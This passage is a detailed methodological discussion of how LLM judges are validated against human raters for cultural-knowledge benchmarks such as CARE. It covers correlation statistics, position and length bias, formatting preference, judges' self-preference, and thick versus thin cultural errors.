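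*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) is a good example of how to report agreement with human raters, though its subject is far from culture. Five experts labelled the same material as the judges. For one criterion, the judge's weighted κ was 0.84, while κ between pairs of experts ranged from 0.74 to 0.90. The paper also reports confidence intervals and the full table of labels, which shows whether the errors tend to go in one direction.

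Agreement between two judges is a poor substitute for a human baseline. The two judges that Arif and colleagues used agreed with each other on 94.4 percent of all responses (κ = 0.88), more than either agreed with people. This suggests that they share some errors, although the figures come from different samples. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) also found that, in comparisons between models, different judges tended to disagree with the human vote in the same cases, and that a majority vote of five judges did no better than the best single judge.

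### How Guo and colleagues validated GPT-4o

Guo and colleagues report three correlations between GPT-4o and native speakers. They also had additional native speakers rate some of the answers again, to measure how well people agree with each other:

| Comparison | Pearson | Spearman | Kendall | Krippendorff's α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and native speakers | 0.933 | 0.901 | 0.733 | Not reported |
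| Arab raters | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Chinese raters | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Japanese raters | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

By these figures, GPT-4o's scores correlate with human raters' scores about as well as the raters' scores correlate with each other. This is a strong result, and a much higher correlation would be hard to expect. But the paper doesn't report exact agreement, κ or average difference for the judge, so we can't tell whether its scores are generally too high or too low.

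GPT-4o and the raters seem to use the scale differently. GPT-4o gives more extreme scores than people do, especially at the top. Where people mostly give a 9, GPT-4o divides its scores more evenly between 9 and 10. This hardly affects the correlation, because both are high scores. It matters more for comparing strong models, since many of their answers score in this range. If people rarely distinguish a 9 from a 10, their ratings can't confirm that GPT-4o does so correctly.

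For the human raters, the paper also breaks agreement down by category:

| Category | Chinese raters | Arab raters | Japanese raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Opinion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Social norms | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Commonsense | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Literacy | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The paper labels these figures Spearman correlations in one place and Pearson correlations in another. Raters in every culture agreed most about literacy. Chinese raters agreed less about entities than about opinions, even though entity questions are supposed to have one correct answer. Each additional rater scored answers to only 15 questions per category, and there was only one additional Arab rater, so a few unusual questions could explain such differences.

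Guo and colleagues give no equivalent breakdown for GPT-4o, so its correlation for opinion or norms could be much lower than the overall 0.93. A breakdown would have been useful because the categories use three different judge prompts, and readers can't tell from the overall figure which works best. The researchers could have calculated it without collecting new ratings, since they already had human ratings and a category for every question.

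### What a correlation of 0.93 shows

GPT-4o and the raters used the same reference answer, which may explain part of their agreement. It may also have raised agreement among the raters, so the human figures are a fair baseline for applying CARE's standard but don't show how much native speakers would agree without that standard.

Giving judges and people the same material doesn't guarantee a high correlation, though. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) gave both the same guidelines, opinions and summaries, and had them rate how well the summaries represented the opinions. No correlation exceeded 0.4, either for the very small models among the judges or for the larger ones. So shared material alone doesn't explain GPT-4o's 0.93. Another likely reason is that the answers in CARE differ enormously in quality.

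Correlation can differ greatly between each model's answers and all the answers together, as an invented example shows. A native speaker gives a weak model's three answers 1, 2 and 3 points, and a strong model's three answers 8, 9 and 10. The judge gives the weak model's answers 3, 2 and 1, and the strong model's answers 10, 9 and 8. The judge reverses the order of each model's answers, and Pearson's correlation is −1 for each model but 0.90 for all six answers together. Kendall's τ for all six is 0.20, because it counts every pair that the judge puts in the wrong order.

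The nine models whose answers CARE's raters scored differ almost as much. On Chinese questions, GPT-4o gave them average scores ranging from 3.53 for Mistral-7B, a small French model, to 8.73 for itself. If Guo and colleagues pooled the answers of all nine, a judge could get a high correlation mostly by giving Mistral-7B's bad answers low scores. They don't say which models' answers they included, or how many.

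The Kendall and Spearman figures narrow this down only a little. A judge could sort answers correctly into k equally large groups by quality but order them at random within each group. Ignoring ties, its expected τ would be 1 − 1/k and its expected ρ would be 1 − 1/k². With four groups, these are 0.75 and 0.94, both higher than GPT-4o's results. GPT-4o probably doesn't order good answers at random, but CARE's correlations alone can't rule out something close to it.

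A less extreme assumption is that GPT-4o is equally accurate for good and bad answers. In that case, a standard formula predicts the correlation for a narrower set of answers:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here u is the spread of human scores in the narrower set divided by the spread in the full set. If the scores of good answers vary a third as much as those of all answers, a correlation of 0.93 falls to about 0.65. The correlation falls because the scores vary less, even though the judge is no worse on these answers.

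The same problem occurs when a sample deliberately includes many high and low scores. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) used such a sample to compare judges with human raters of language models' behaviour. According to the paper, this widens the range of scores and raises the agreement figures. Even so, the correlations for individual responses ranged from only 0.14 for deference to 0.60 for guardedness.

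*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured a related effect with real answers. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated with reference scores at 0.47 across all the answers, but at only 0.27 after removing differences between prompts. Most of the variation came from the prompts, because some led to better answers from every model. Choosing the answer GPT-5 scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21 percent of the improvement over random choices that perfect choices would have achieved.

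Landesberg's result is only indirect evidence about CARE. He pooled different prompts, whereas the concern with CARE is mainly about pooling different models, and his reference scores came with the dataset instead of from new human ratings. But the mechanism is the same, because anything that raises or lowers the scores of a whole group of answers can produce a correlation even if the judge can't rank the answers within a group.

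Researchers can check for this by grouping the scores before calculating a correlation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) distinguishes grouping by item, grouping by system and no grouping. For CARE, grouping by question would show whether GPT-4o can rank different models' answers to the same question, and grouping by model would show whether it can tell one model's better answers from its worse ones. Grouping by question would have been easy because the raters had already ranked nine answers to each question.

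How much this matters depends on what the scores are used for. Landesberg accepts that an overall correlation can be appropriate for comparing models across many prompts, which is what CARE does. Random errors partly cancel out in an average over 150 questions, so GPT-4o's scores are good evidence that it answers questions about China better than Mistral-7B.

High correlations with human scores are much weaker evidence for small differences between models than for large ones. If the human scores have a standard deviation of about 3 points, a correlation of 0.93 leaves a typical error of about 1 point per answer, even after correcting for any constant difference between the judge's scores and the human scores. Over 150 questions, independent errors of that size would typically shift the gap between two models by about 0.12 points, which is as large as GPT-4o's lead over Qwen2.5-72B on the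 Chinese questions. Errors that consistently favour one model's style would not cancel out.

### High agreement with the wrong scores

Early research on general knowledge questions showed that a judge can agree with human raters on most answers and still give inaccurate total scores. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had judge models mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions as correct or incorrect, using reference answers. This should be an easy task, and human raters agreed with their majority verdict 98.5 percent of the time. Yet some judge models with over 90 percent agreement gave a model a total score more than 10 percentage points away from the human score.

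Percent agreement was probably an average over the nine models, and the judge did much worse on some of them. If a judge and a person disagree on fewer than 10 percent of a model's answers, their total scores for that model can't differ by 10 points. Average agreement can therefore be high even when the judge's score for one model is far off, and an error like that distorts a ranking.

Thakur and colleagues recommend Scott's π (pi), which works like κ but calculates chance agreement from both raters' labels combined. Cohen's κ uses each rater's labels separately, so it partly adjusts for differences in strictness between raters, which researchers may want to measure. In their study, when π was above 0.80, the judges' total scores were within about 5 points of the human ones. The choice between π and κ often makes little difference. For the table from *The Culture Within*, κ is 0.716, π is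 0.713 and α is 0.714.

Thakur and colleagues also found the opposite case, where a judge with mediocre agreement ranked the models almost perfectly. This judge simply marked an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer. Its π was only 0.64, but its ranking of the nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, because its errors were consistent enough to leave the order nearly unchanged. The Igbo answers that Uzor and colleagues studied are another case where a judge got the order right but the scores wrong.

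Judges with the same percent agreement can differ in how well they rank models. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) simulated judges that agreed with people on the same share of pairwise comparisons but made their errors on different pairs. Judges that mixed up models of very different quality produced much worse rankings than judges that erred mainly on pairs of similar quality.

Reporting more statistics doesn't necessarily explain why judges and people disagree. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared Pearson's correlation, κ and α for several judges and found broadly similar patterns, which gave little insight into the disagreements. A simple average error can be more useful because it is easier to interpret. In *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026), judges ranked five models somewhat as people did (Spearman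 correlation 0.60), but with so few models this could easily be chance. The average error was 0.91 points on a scale from 1 to 5, which is large.

### Agreement with which people, and on which answers?

A judge's agreement with people also depends on the answers in the validation set. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts. The model's κ with human annotators was 0.78 for the original concepts and 0.24 for altered ones. A judge of cultural answers could have a similar weakness if its validation set contains many obvious errors but few subtle ones.

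The choice of raters can matter even more. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge, Qwen2.5-32B, with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 news summaries. Across four aspects of quality, the judge's correlations ranged from 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and from 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers.

The crowdworkers agreed with each other fairly well, which suggests that they weren't rating carelessly. A single crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four. The experts' ratings were no better than the judge's scores at predicting the crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers' ratings seem to have depended partly on the article and hardly at all on which system summarised it. The system explained about 1 percent of the variation in their ratings, compared with 18 to 34 percent in the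 experts' ratings.

Narayanan doesn't establish why the groups differed, and their procedures differed slightly. The experts rated the summaries twice and could see each other's first ratings the second time. The result also comes from only one dataset, which isn't about culture. Still, it is a good reason not to treat high agreement among raters as proof that they are measuring the right thing.

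For CARE, the Chinese and Arab raters were university students, and the Japanese raters were mostly workers with degrees who had lived abroad. Guo and colleagues wanted people with such experience because they notice customs that others take for granted, which makes sense for writing questions. But GPT-4o's correlation of 0.93 is with this group, and it might agree less with older people who have never left their region, particularly about manners.

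## Effects of answer order, length and authorship

A judge's errors distort a ranking most when they consistently favour one kind of answer. Researchers have mainly studied whether judges favour an answer because of its place in the prompt, its length or the model that wrote it.

### Position bias and the swap test

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Researchers test for it by showing a judge the same two answers in both orders and counting how often the verdict changes. A judge that responds only to content picks the same answer both times.

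Suppose a judge compares answers by two models, X and Y, to ten questions about manners:

| Pairs | Winner when X comes first | Winner when Y comes first | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | X | X | X wins in both orders |
| 4–6 | Y | Y | Y wins in both orders |
| 7–9 | X | Y | The first answer wins |
| 10 | Y | X | The second answer wins |

The verdict changes on four of the ten pairs, so the flip rate is 40 percent. A researcher who used only the first order would report that X beat Y by 6 to 4, and one who used only the second would report that Y beat X by 6 to 4. The usual remedy is to count a win only if both orders agree and to record a tie otherwise. Here, each model gets three wins, and the other four pairs are ties.

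The flip rate doesn't show which position the judge favours. In the example, the answer shown first wins 12 of the 20 comparisons, or 60 percent. If the answer shown first had won both times in two of the last four pairs, and the answer shown second had won both times in the other two, the flip rate would still be 40 percent, but each position would win half the comparisons. That pattern suggests uncertainty rather than a preference for one position.

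Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran the swap test on 17 judges. On MT-Bench, the judges changed their verdict on an average of 9.9 percent of pairs, with rates ranging from 3.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 18.9 percent for Qwen 3 8B, a small Chinese model. The average rose to 17.3 percent on JudgeBench, a harder set of questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. GPT-4o mini's rate rose from 12.7 to 38.0 percent, while the rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell slightly, to about 2 percent.

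Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge in the study, and its verdicts on the same material matched almost perfectly from run to run (α = 0.992). A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable too, so running a judge several times with the answers in the same order can't reveal position bias.

Norman and colleagues also report a position bias score, which is the distance between the first answer's win rate and 50 percent. This score is hard to interpret because a judge that declares many ties will pick the first answer in less than half of all comparisons even if it has no preference for either position. Qwen 3 8B scores 0.192, but without ties, a flip rate of 18.9 percent could move the win rate by at most 0.095.

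Older models can be far more sensitive to answer order. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four families of 2024 models on pairs of answers to 194 general prompts in English. Swapping the two answers changed the verdict on 55.4 percent of pairs. The judges picked the first answer 77.8 percent of the time overall, so when the verdict changed, they must nearly always have picked whichever answer came first.

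### Why close pairs are most exposed

Some verdicts change simply because the judge is unsure. Suppose a judge leans towards one answer because of its content and picks it with probability p each time, regardless of order. The chance that its two verdicts differ is:

2p(1 − p)

The formula gives a flip rate of 9.5 percent for a clear case with p = 0.95 and 48 percent for a close one with p = 0.6. It can't go above 50 percent, so Awuni and colleagues conclude that a higher flip rate can't come from this kind of noise alone. Gemma 2, a Google model, changed its verdict on 78.8 percent of pairs. A judge that ignored content and chose the first answer 88 percent of the time would produce the same rate.

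True position bias also mainly affects verdicts on answers of similar quality. If a judge adds half a point on a ten-point scale to whichever answer comes first, an answer that deserves 8 beats one that deserves 6 in either order. But if the answers deserve 8.0 and 7.8, whichever comes first wins.

Pairs of answers close in quality are probably common on opinion questions. Two good answers about whether Chinese people like stinky tofu could both explain that tastes differ, with one adding more about regions and the other more about the smell. CARE's average scores fit this expectation. In Guo and colleagues' results, the averages of six large models span 2.1 points for Chinese opinion questions and 1.8 for norms, compared with 3.3 for entities and 3.6 for literacy. Averages can hide large differences on single questions, but pairwise comparisons would probably produce more near-ties on opinion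 and norms than on entities and literacy.

### When swapping the order helps

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026; not the study of the same title by Thakur and colleagues) compares ways of reducing bias in language model judges. Five judges compared pairs of answers from MT-Bench and LLMBar. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label, first with the answers in one order, and then with both orders tried and conflicting verdicts recorded as ties.

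| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Swapping helped every judge on MT-Bench, though only the gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash was statistically significant. It hurt every judge on LLMBar, and the losses for Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama were significant even after correcting for the number of tests.

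The main reason is that the swap rule produces more ties. In the MT-Bench sample, people had labelled 24 percent of the pairs as ties, but four of the five judges declared only 3 or 4 percent to be ties when they saw the answers in only one order. Some of the ties added by the rule were correct. On LLMBar a tie is always wrong, so the rule could only turn correct verdicts into errors or replace one kind of error with another.

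For cultural questions, the choice should therefore depend on whether a tie can be a correct verdict. A tie can often be correct when both answers are fair summaries of opinion. But if one answer describes a funeral custom correctly and the other gets it wrong, a tie hides a serious mistake. It would be better to send such a pair to a native speaker when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the answers.

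Asking the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict worked better than swapping did on LLMBar. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement from 74.0 to 87.0 percent and GPT-4o's from 73.4 to 76.4 percent, without a second call to the model.

Soumik also showed the judges pairs of identical answers and found almost no position bias, with scores of at most 0.04. This test is easy to pass, because a judge can detect that the texts are the same and declare a tie. On real MT-Bench pairs, GPT-4o's verdicts produced 14 ties with one order and 83 under the swap rule, so order, or random variation between calls, affected a substantial share of them.

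### What single-answer scoring avoids

CARE's judge is given only one candidate answer at a time, so the order of candidates can't affect its scores. But the judge, GPT-4o, could still give more weight to the first criterion in the prompt, or score the candidate differently because the reference comes before it. *Judge's Verdict* runs the judge with the reference and the candidate in both orders, presumably because their order could affect the score.

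An order effect that is the same for every answer does little harm to a ranking. If putting the reference first lowers every answer's score by 0.3 points, all models lose the same amount. The effect would matter more if it were strongest for answers whose examples differ from those in the reference, since some models may write such answers more often. Researchers can check this by rearranging the prompt and scoring a sample again.

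If researchers put several answers into one prompt to save money, the judge is again comparing answers, because the first can set the standard for the next. The order of the answers could also have affected the human ratings in CARE, because native speakers ranked nine answers to a question before they scored them.

### Verbosity bias and useful detail

Verbosity bias is a tendency to prefer a longer answer when the extra length adds nothing useful. A judge that gives higher scores to longer answers doesn't necessarily have this bias, because useful detail makes an answer longer and CARE's criteria explicitly reward thoroughness.

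The short answer to the question about first names is "No, people generally consider it impolite." Adding "Say 'Teacher Wang' or 'Aunt Li' instead" makes the answer more useful because it gives a visitor alternatives. Adding "Politeness matters in every society and helps people get along" makes the answer longer but no more useful, so an unbiased judge would reward only the first addition.

Soumik tested this difference with two kinds of pairs. For 50 pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an answer and an expanded version that was meant to elaborate without adding facts. The answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. Another 25 pairs each contained a thorough answer of about 485 words and a version cut to about 40 percent of that length. A good judge should prefer the longer answer in these pairs because it is more complete.

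The bias score for the expanded pairs is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. A judge that picks the longer answer 70 percent of the time and the shorter one 30 percent has a score of +0.40.

Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias differently, as the correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict on MT-Bench pairs. All 21 judges scored below 0.011, and the researchers concluded that sensitivity to length has fallen substantially in recent models. The five judges in Soumik's study are among the 21, so the results can be compared directly:

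| Judge | Preference for the longer of two expanded-pair answers (Soumik) | Correct choices on truncated pairs (Soumik) | Correlation between length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% | 0.0011 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% | 0.0025 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% | 0.0009 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% | 0.0031 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% | 0.0035 |

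The choice of models can't explain the disagreement, since both studies used the same five. If anything, the order of the models is reversed, as the two judges that didn't favour longer answers in Soumik's test have the highest correlations in the other study. These correlations are all tiny, however.

The measures differ because Soumik's pairs try to hold content constant, so a preference for length shows up directly, whereas in ordinary MT-Bench pairs content varies too. A judge might favour padding when two answers are equally good but rightly reject long answers that ramble or contain mistakes, and the two tendencies could cancel out. A correlation of zero is also not necessarily correct. If people prefer longer answers on MT-Bench because they are more complete, an unbiased judge should also have a positive correlation. It would be more informative to compare the judge's correlation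 with the human raters' correlation on the same pairs.

The values from Norman and colleagues are also surprisingly small. With 2,391 pairs, chance alone would typically produce a correlation of about 0.02 in either direction. The values may be small because the models judged each pair in both orders. If the calculation didn't reverse the length difference when the answers swapped places, a real preference for length would cancel out, but it isn't clear whether this happened. The researchers warn that they used only one prompt and switched off reasoning in the models that have it.

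Soumik's test used only 50 pairs, so the margin of error can be as large as 0.28. Claude's preference for shorter answers may therefore be chance, and the +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash is also uncertain. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are large enough to be convincing. But in 16 of the pairs, the version meant to be longer was shorter than the original, so the longer answer wasn't the padded one. Some of the elaboration may also have been useful to a reader.

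GPT-4o's score seems to depend on the judge prompt. It was −0.04 with a minimal prompt, +0.26 when Soumik asked the model to reason step by step, and +0.28 with a prompt that combined reasoning, swapped orders and a five-part rubric that included completeness and depth of reasoning. CARE also has GPT-4o comment on several criteria, including depth or comprehensiveness, before it gives a score. The neutral result from the minimal prompt is therefore weak evidence that length doesn't affect CARE's scores.

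GPT-4o gave low scores to web pages in CARE, which suggests that length alone isn't enough for a high score. But those pages often didn't answer the question directly, so their scores are weak evidence of how length affects the scores of direct answers.

### Formatting as a related problem

Longer answers from language models often contain headings, bullet points and bold text, so a preference for formatting can look like a preference for length. Soumik compared answers with the same content, formatted in Markdown or written in plain prose. Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown, with scores from +0.40 to +0.76, while the fifth, GPT-4o, scored only +0.10. In a small check with 30 pairs, two people preferred the formatted version 57 percent of the time, compared with 73 to 97 percent for the same four judges.

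The preference was weakest for creative writing and strongest for technical and factual questions. Questions about culture could fall anywhere in this range. Bullet points may well make a list of polite forms of address easier to use, but they don't make an account of mixed opinions fairer. As an easy precaution, researchers who want to compare cultural knowledge can remove the formatting before judging.

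### Length-controlled scoring

Researchers can also correct for length after the judge has given its verdicts. Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled win rates in 2024. This method estimates how much length affects the verdicts, then predicts what they would be if both models' answers were equally long.

A simple version uses logistic regression, which predicts the probability of one of two outcomes:

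log[p / (1 − p)] = a + bL

Here p is the probability that model X beats model Y, and L is how many hundreds of words longer X's answer is than Y's. The regression estimates a, X's advantage at equal length, and b, the effect of an extra hundred words.

Suppose the estimates are a = −0.1 and b = 0.5. When X's answer is 120 words longer, the right-hand side is −0.1 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.5, so X wins about 62 percent of the time. Setting L to zero leaves −0.1, which gives X a win rate of about 48 percent and removes its apparent lead.

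The same idea works for single-answer scoring. Researchers can predict each score from the question, the model and the length of the answer, then compare the models' predicted scores at the same length. Using the logarithm of length often makes sense, because 100 extra words probably matter more in a short answer than in a long one.

However, the regression doesn't separate useful detail from padding. An answer about gifts in China may be long because it explains which gifts to avoid and how customs differ between families. If such details improve the answers, setting the length difference to zero removes credit that the model deserves. This is a particular risk for questions about norms and opinions, where qualifications and exceptions make answers longer.

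Human ratings provide a better correction for length. Researchers can use length to predict the difference between the judge's score and the native speakers' average score for the same answer, instead of the judge's score alone. If the speakers reward extra detail as much as the judge does, both scores rise equally and the detail isn't counted as bias. Any remaining effect of length reflects the judge's preference for longer answers beyond that of the speakers, though the speakers could share some of the bias.

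Changing the prompt is less reliable. No strategy that Soumik tested reduced verbosity bias in every judge, and step-by-step reasoning increased the preference for longer answers in four of the five. Researchers who add an instruction to ignore length, like the one in NORMCRAFT's prompt, should test with expanded answers whether it works.

### Self-preference and family preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour answers that it or a related model wrote. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists "self-enhancement bias" as another name for it. Self-preference is hard to measure, since a model may choose its own answer because that answer is better.

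Awuni and colleagues show that the obvious measure can be misleading. They used models from four families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5), and a judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders. A related model supplied the answers for the judge's own family, so no judge saw its own answers. They then calculated how much support each judge gave each family, counting a win as 1 and a tie as one half.

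The gap between a judge's support for its own family's answers and its support for other families' answers mostly reflected how good the answers were, rather than the judge's bias. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62 percent support and the other families' answers 46 percent on average, while the Yi judge gave Yi's answers about the same support as the others. Judges from other families also gave Qwen's answers the most support and Yi's the least. Across the four families, the gap had a correlation of 0.95 with a model's overall strength.

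A better method keeps the answers the same and changes the judge:

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The Llama figures don't subtract exactly because of rounding. All four families did better with their own judge, by 6.7 points on average, and Qwen and Yi had the same preference. The effect didn't shrink when the researchers controlled for answer length, estimated model strength or, on a smaller set, the verdicts of two human annotators. Those annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 pairs, so small differences in quality may remain.

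This is good evidence that family preference exists, but the judges were 2024 models and most of their verdicts depended on answer order. The swap rule also hides some of the preference, because it counts a pair as a tie whenever the verdict changes after the answers are swapped. On pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the average difference was 21.1 points. This isn't a corrected estimate, because those pairs are a selected set and far more of them come from the steadier Qwen judge than from Gemma. It does show that a judge with strong position bias can appear to have little family preference.

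Familiarity may explain part of the effect. A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. On a typical token, the judges assigned a probability of about 50 percent in answers from their own family and 25 percent in answers from others. When the researchers added this difference to their statistical model, the estimated family preference fell by 61 percent. They don't claim that familiarity causes the preference, since some other factor might make an answer both more predictable to a judge and more highly rated. Testing this would require changing how predictable an answer is without changing its quality.

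Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether judges favour their own answers over others of similar quality. Two separate models, versions of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated all the answers from 0 to 10. Two answers to the same question counted as equally good if their average ratings differed by no more than 0.25. The researchers measured how often a judge chose its own answer in such pairs, then subtracted a baseline measured on pairs without the judge's own answers, to account for general preferences such as one for a certain style.

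Among 20 models, the more capable ones did not reliably show less self-preference, and several of the most capable strongly favoured their own answers. This is a reason not to choose a judge only for its general ability. But the threshold for counting answers as equal in quality was narrow compared with the error in the ratings, since the two rating models differed by 0.54 points on average when they scored the same answer. Three experts who grouped answers by quality agreed with the automatic method on 79.8 percent of pairs in a deliberately difficult sample, so about a fifth of those pairs may be misclassified.

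Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference by 31.5 percent on average by having the judge compare the answers on separate criteria instead of giving one overall verdict. CARE's prompts do this only partly. They require GPT-4o to comment on each criterion but don't specify how to combine the criteria into a single score.

Another option is to use judges from several model families, as long as no candidate's family dominates the panel. In Awuni and colleagues' study, a panel with one judge from the same family as one of the candidates reached a different outcome from a balanced panel on 18.5 percent of comparisons.

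### GPT-4o as a judge of its own answers

In CARE, GPT-4o scored its own answers alongside those of other models. For questions about Arab culture, it gave itself an average of 8.05 and DeepSeek-v3, a Chinese model, 8.04. The difference is only one or two points in total over 150 answers, so even a very slight self-preference could have put GPT-4o first. It gave DeepSeek-v3 higher averages than itself for Chinese culture (9.16 versus 8.73) and Japanese culture (8.45 versus 8.27).

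GPT-4o didn't put itself first everywhere, but self-preference is still possible, because DeepSeek-v3's lead might have been larger with a different judge. The family study's average of 6.7 points doesn't resolve this, because it refers to the share of pairwise wins and can't be converted into points on CARE's scale.

Self-preference could also change what the results seem to show about culture. GPT-4o scored highest on Chinese opinion questions, with 9.43 against 9.30 for DeepSeek-v3, although DeepSeek-v3 scored higher in the other four categories. Guo and colleagues suggest that more balanced and thoughtful opinions may appear in foreign languages, which would help GPT-4o. Another possible explanation is that GPT-4o, as the judge, favors its own way of presenting opinions. Opinion answers can take many acceptable forms, so such a preference could affect their scores more than those of answers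 about where a wine comes from. The Japanese results don't fit this explanation well, because GPT-4o gave its own opinion answers 8.37 and DeepSeek-v3's 8.87.

Guo and colleagues have much of the data for a proper test of self-preference, because native speakers rated answers by GPT-4o and eight other models. For each model, they could subtract the average human score from the average score GPT-4o gave. If GPT-4o scored its own answers 0.4 points higher than people did, and other models' answers 0.2 points higher, the estimated self-preference would be 0.2 points. General leniency would cancel out because it raises all the models' scores.

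This comparison should use answers that people gave similar scores. GPT-4o gives a 10 more often than people do, which raises the scores of very good answers from any model. Its own answers are among the best, so without this precaution its more frequent 10s could look like self-preference.

DeepSeek-v3 was not among the nine models whose answers people rated, so checking GPT-4o's narrow lead over it in Arabic would require new human ratings or another judge. A judge from a third model family would be cheaper. If that judge scored GPT-4o clearly below DeepSeek-v3, this would suggest that GPT-4o had favoured its own answers, although the new judge could have biases too.

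Self-preference is less of a threat to CARE's main finding, that training on native speakers' preferences improves smaller models. Guo and colleagues compared CARE with UltraFeedback and with OpenOrca, a dataset that ranks answers by GPT-4, the predecessor of GPT-4o, above those of a Llama model. Training on either dataset might make a model write more like GPT-4, which might raise its scores from GPT-4o. Yet models trained on CARE with the same method scored higher in all but one comparison with these datasets. If GPT-4o does give higher scores to related models, CARE's advantage may be somewhat larger than the scores show.

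### Testing for these biases on cultural questions

The studies by Norman, Awuni, Soumik and their colleagues used general material in English, such as mathematics, coding, factual questions and writing. None focused on customs or opinions, and Norman and colleagues warn against applying their results to judging in other languages. Soumik says that the controlled pairs can't replace an audit in "culturally sensitive contexts". The size of each bias on CARE's questions is therefore uncertain and could differ between categories.

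A test for length bias would need answers by native speakers, because a language model's attempt at padding may contain cultural mistakes. For each of 50 questions about social norms, a native speaker could write a short answer, a padded version, and a version as long as the padded one that adds a real exception or a useful example. Other native speakers would confirm that only the last version is better than the short answer. A judge that follows the rubric would give extra points only to that version, while a judge that rewards length would give both longer versions the same extra points.

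Researchers could also use the short answers to test whether authorship affects a judge's preferences. They could ask GPT-4o to write answers of the same length and have native speakers pick out pairs of equal quality. A judge that consistently preferred the GPT-4o answers in these pairs would be penalising the way native speakers write about their own culture, a bias that CARE's comparisons between models can't reveal.

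## Cultural errors that judges detect and miss

A judge with none of these biases could still overlook mistakes that native speakers notice at once. *JuICE* gives two examples from stories that language models wrote. One story, set in Bangladesh, puts its main character in a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. Another, set in Indonesia, presents jasmine as a pleasant city smell, although Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. Both details are possible, so a fact-checker would probably accept them.

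### Thin and thick errors

The terms for this difference are thin and thick description. Geertz (1973), who took the idea from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, explains it in *The Interpretation of Cultures* with the example of two boys who each quickly close their right eye. One has a twitch, and the other is winking at a friend. A third boy might be making fun of the wink, or practising his parody in front of a mirror. A camera would record the same movement each time. A thin description gives only the movement, while a thick description explains what it means to the people involved.

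Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, applied it to AI-generated images. They held workshops with 37 people from India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka, who had written prompts about their own cultures and commented on the resulting images. Accuracy turned out to be only one of five things these people looked for. *JuICE* adapts all five to text:

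| Kind of error | Example from the image workshops | Example from *JuICE* |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy (thin) | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower has the wrong shape | An Indonesian university offers a degree that it doesn't have |
| Incoherence (thick) | People go boating at a Sikh place of worship | Visitors to an educational garden make traditional snacks |
| Specificity (thick) | Women in Pakistan wear Arab-style clothes | "Religious activities" and Islamic study sessions are treated as the same thing |
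| Connotation (thick) | All the men in Pakistan have beards, which evokes a Western stereotype | The scent of jasmine is "a harbinger of peace" |
| Missingness (thick) | Images of Sri Lanka, an island, never show a beach | A list of Indonesia's minority religions leaves out Catholicism and Confucianism |

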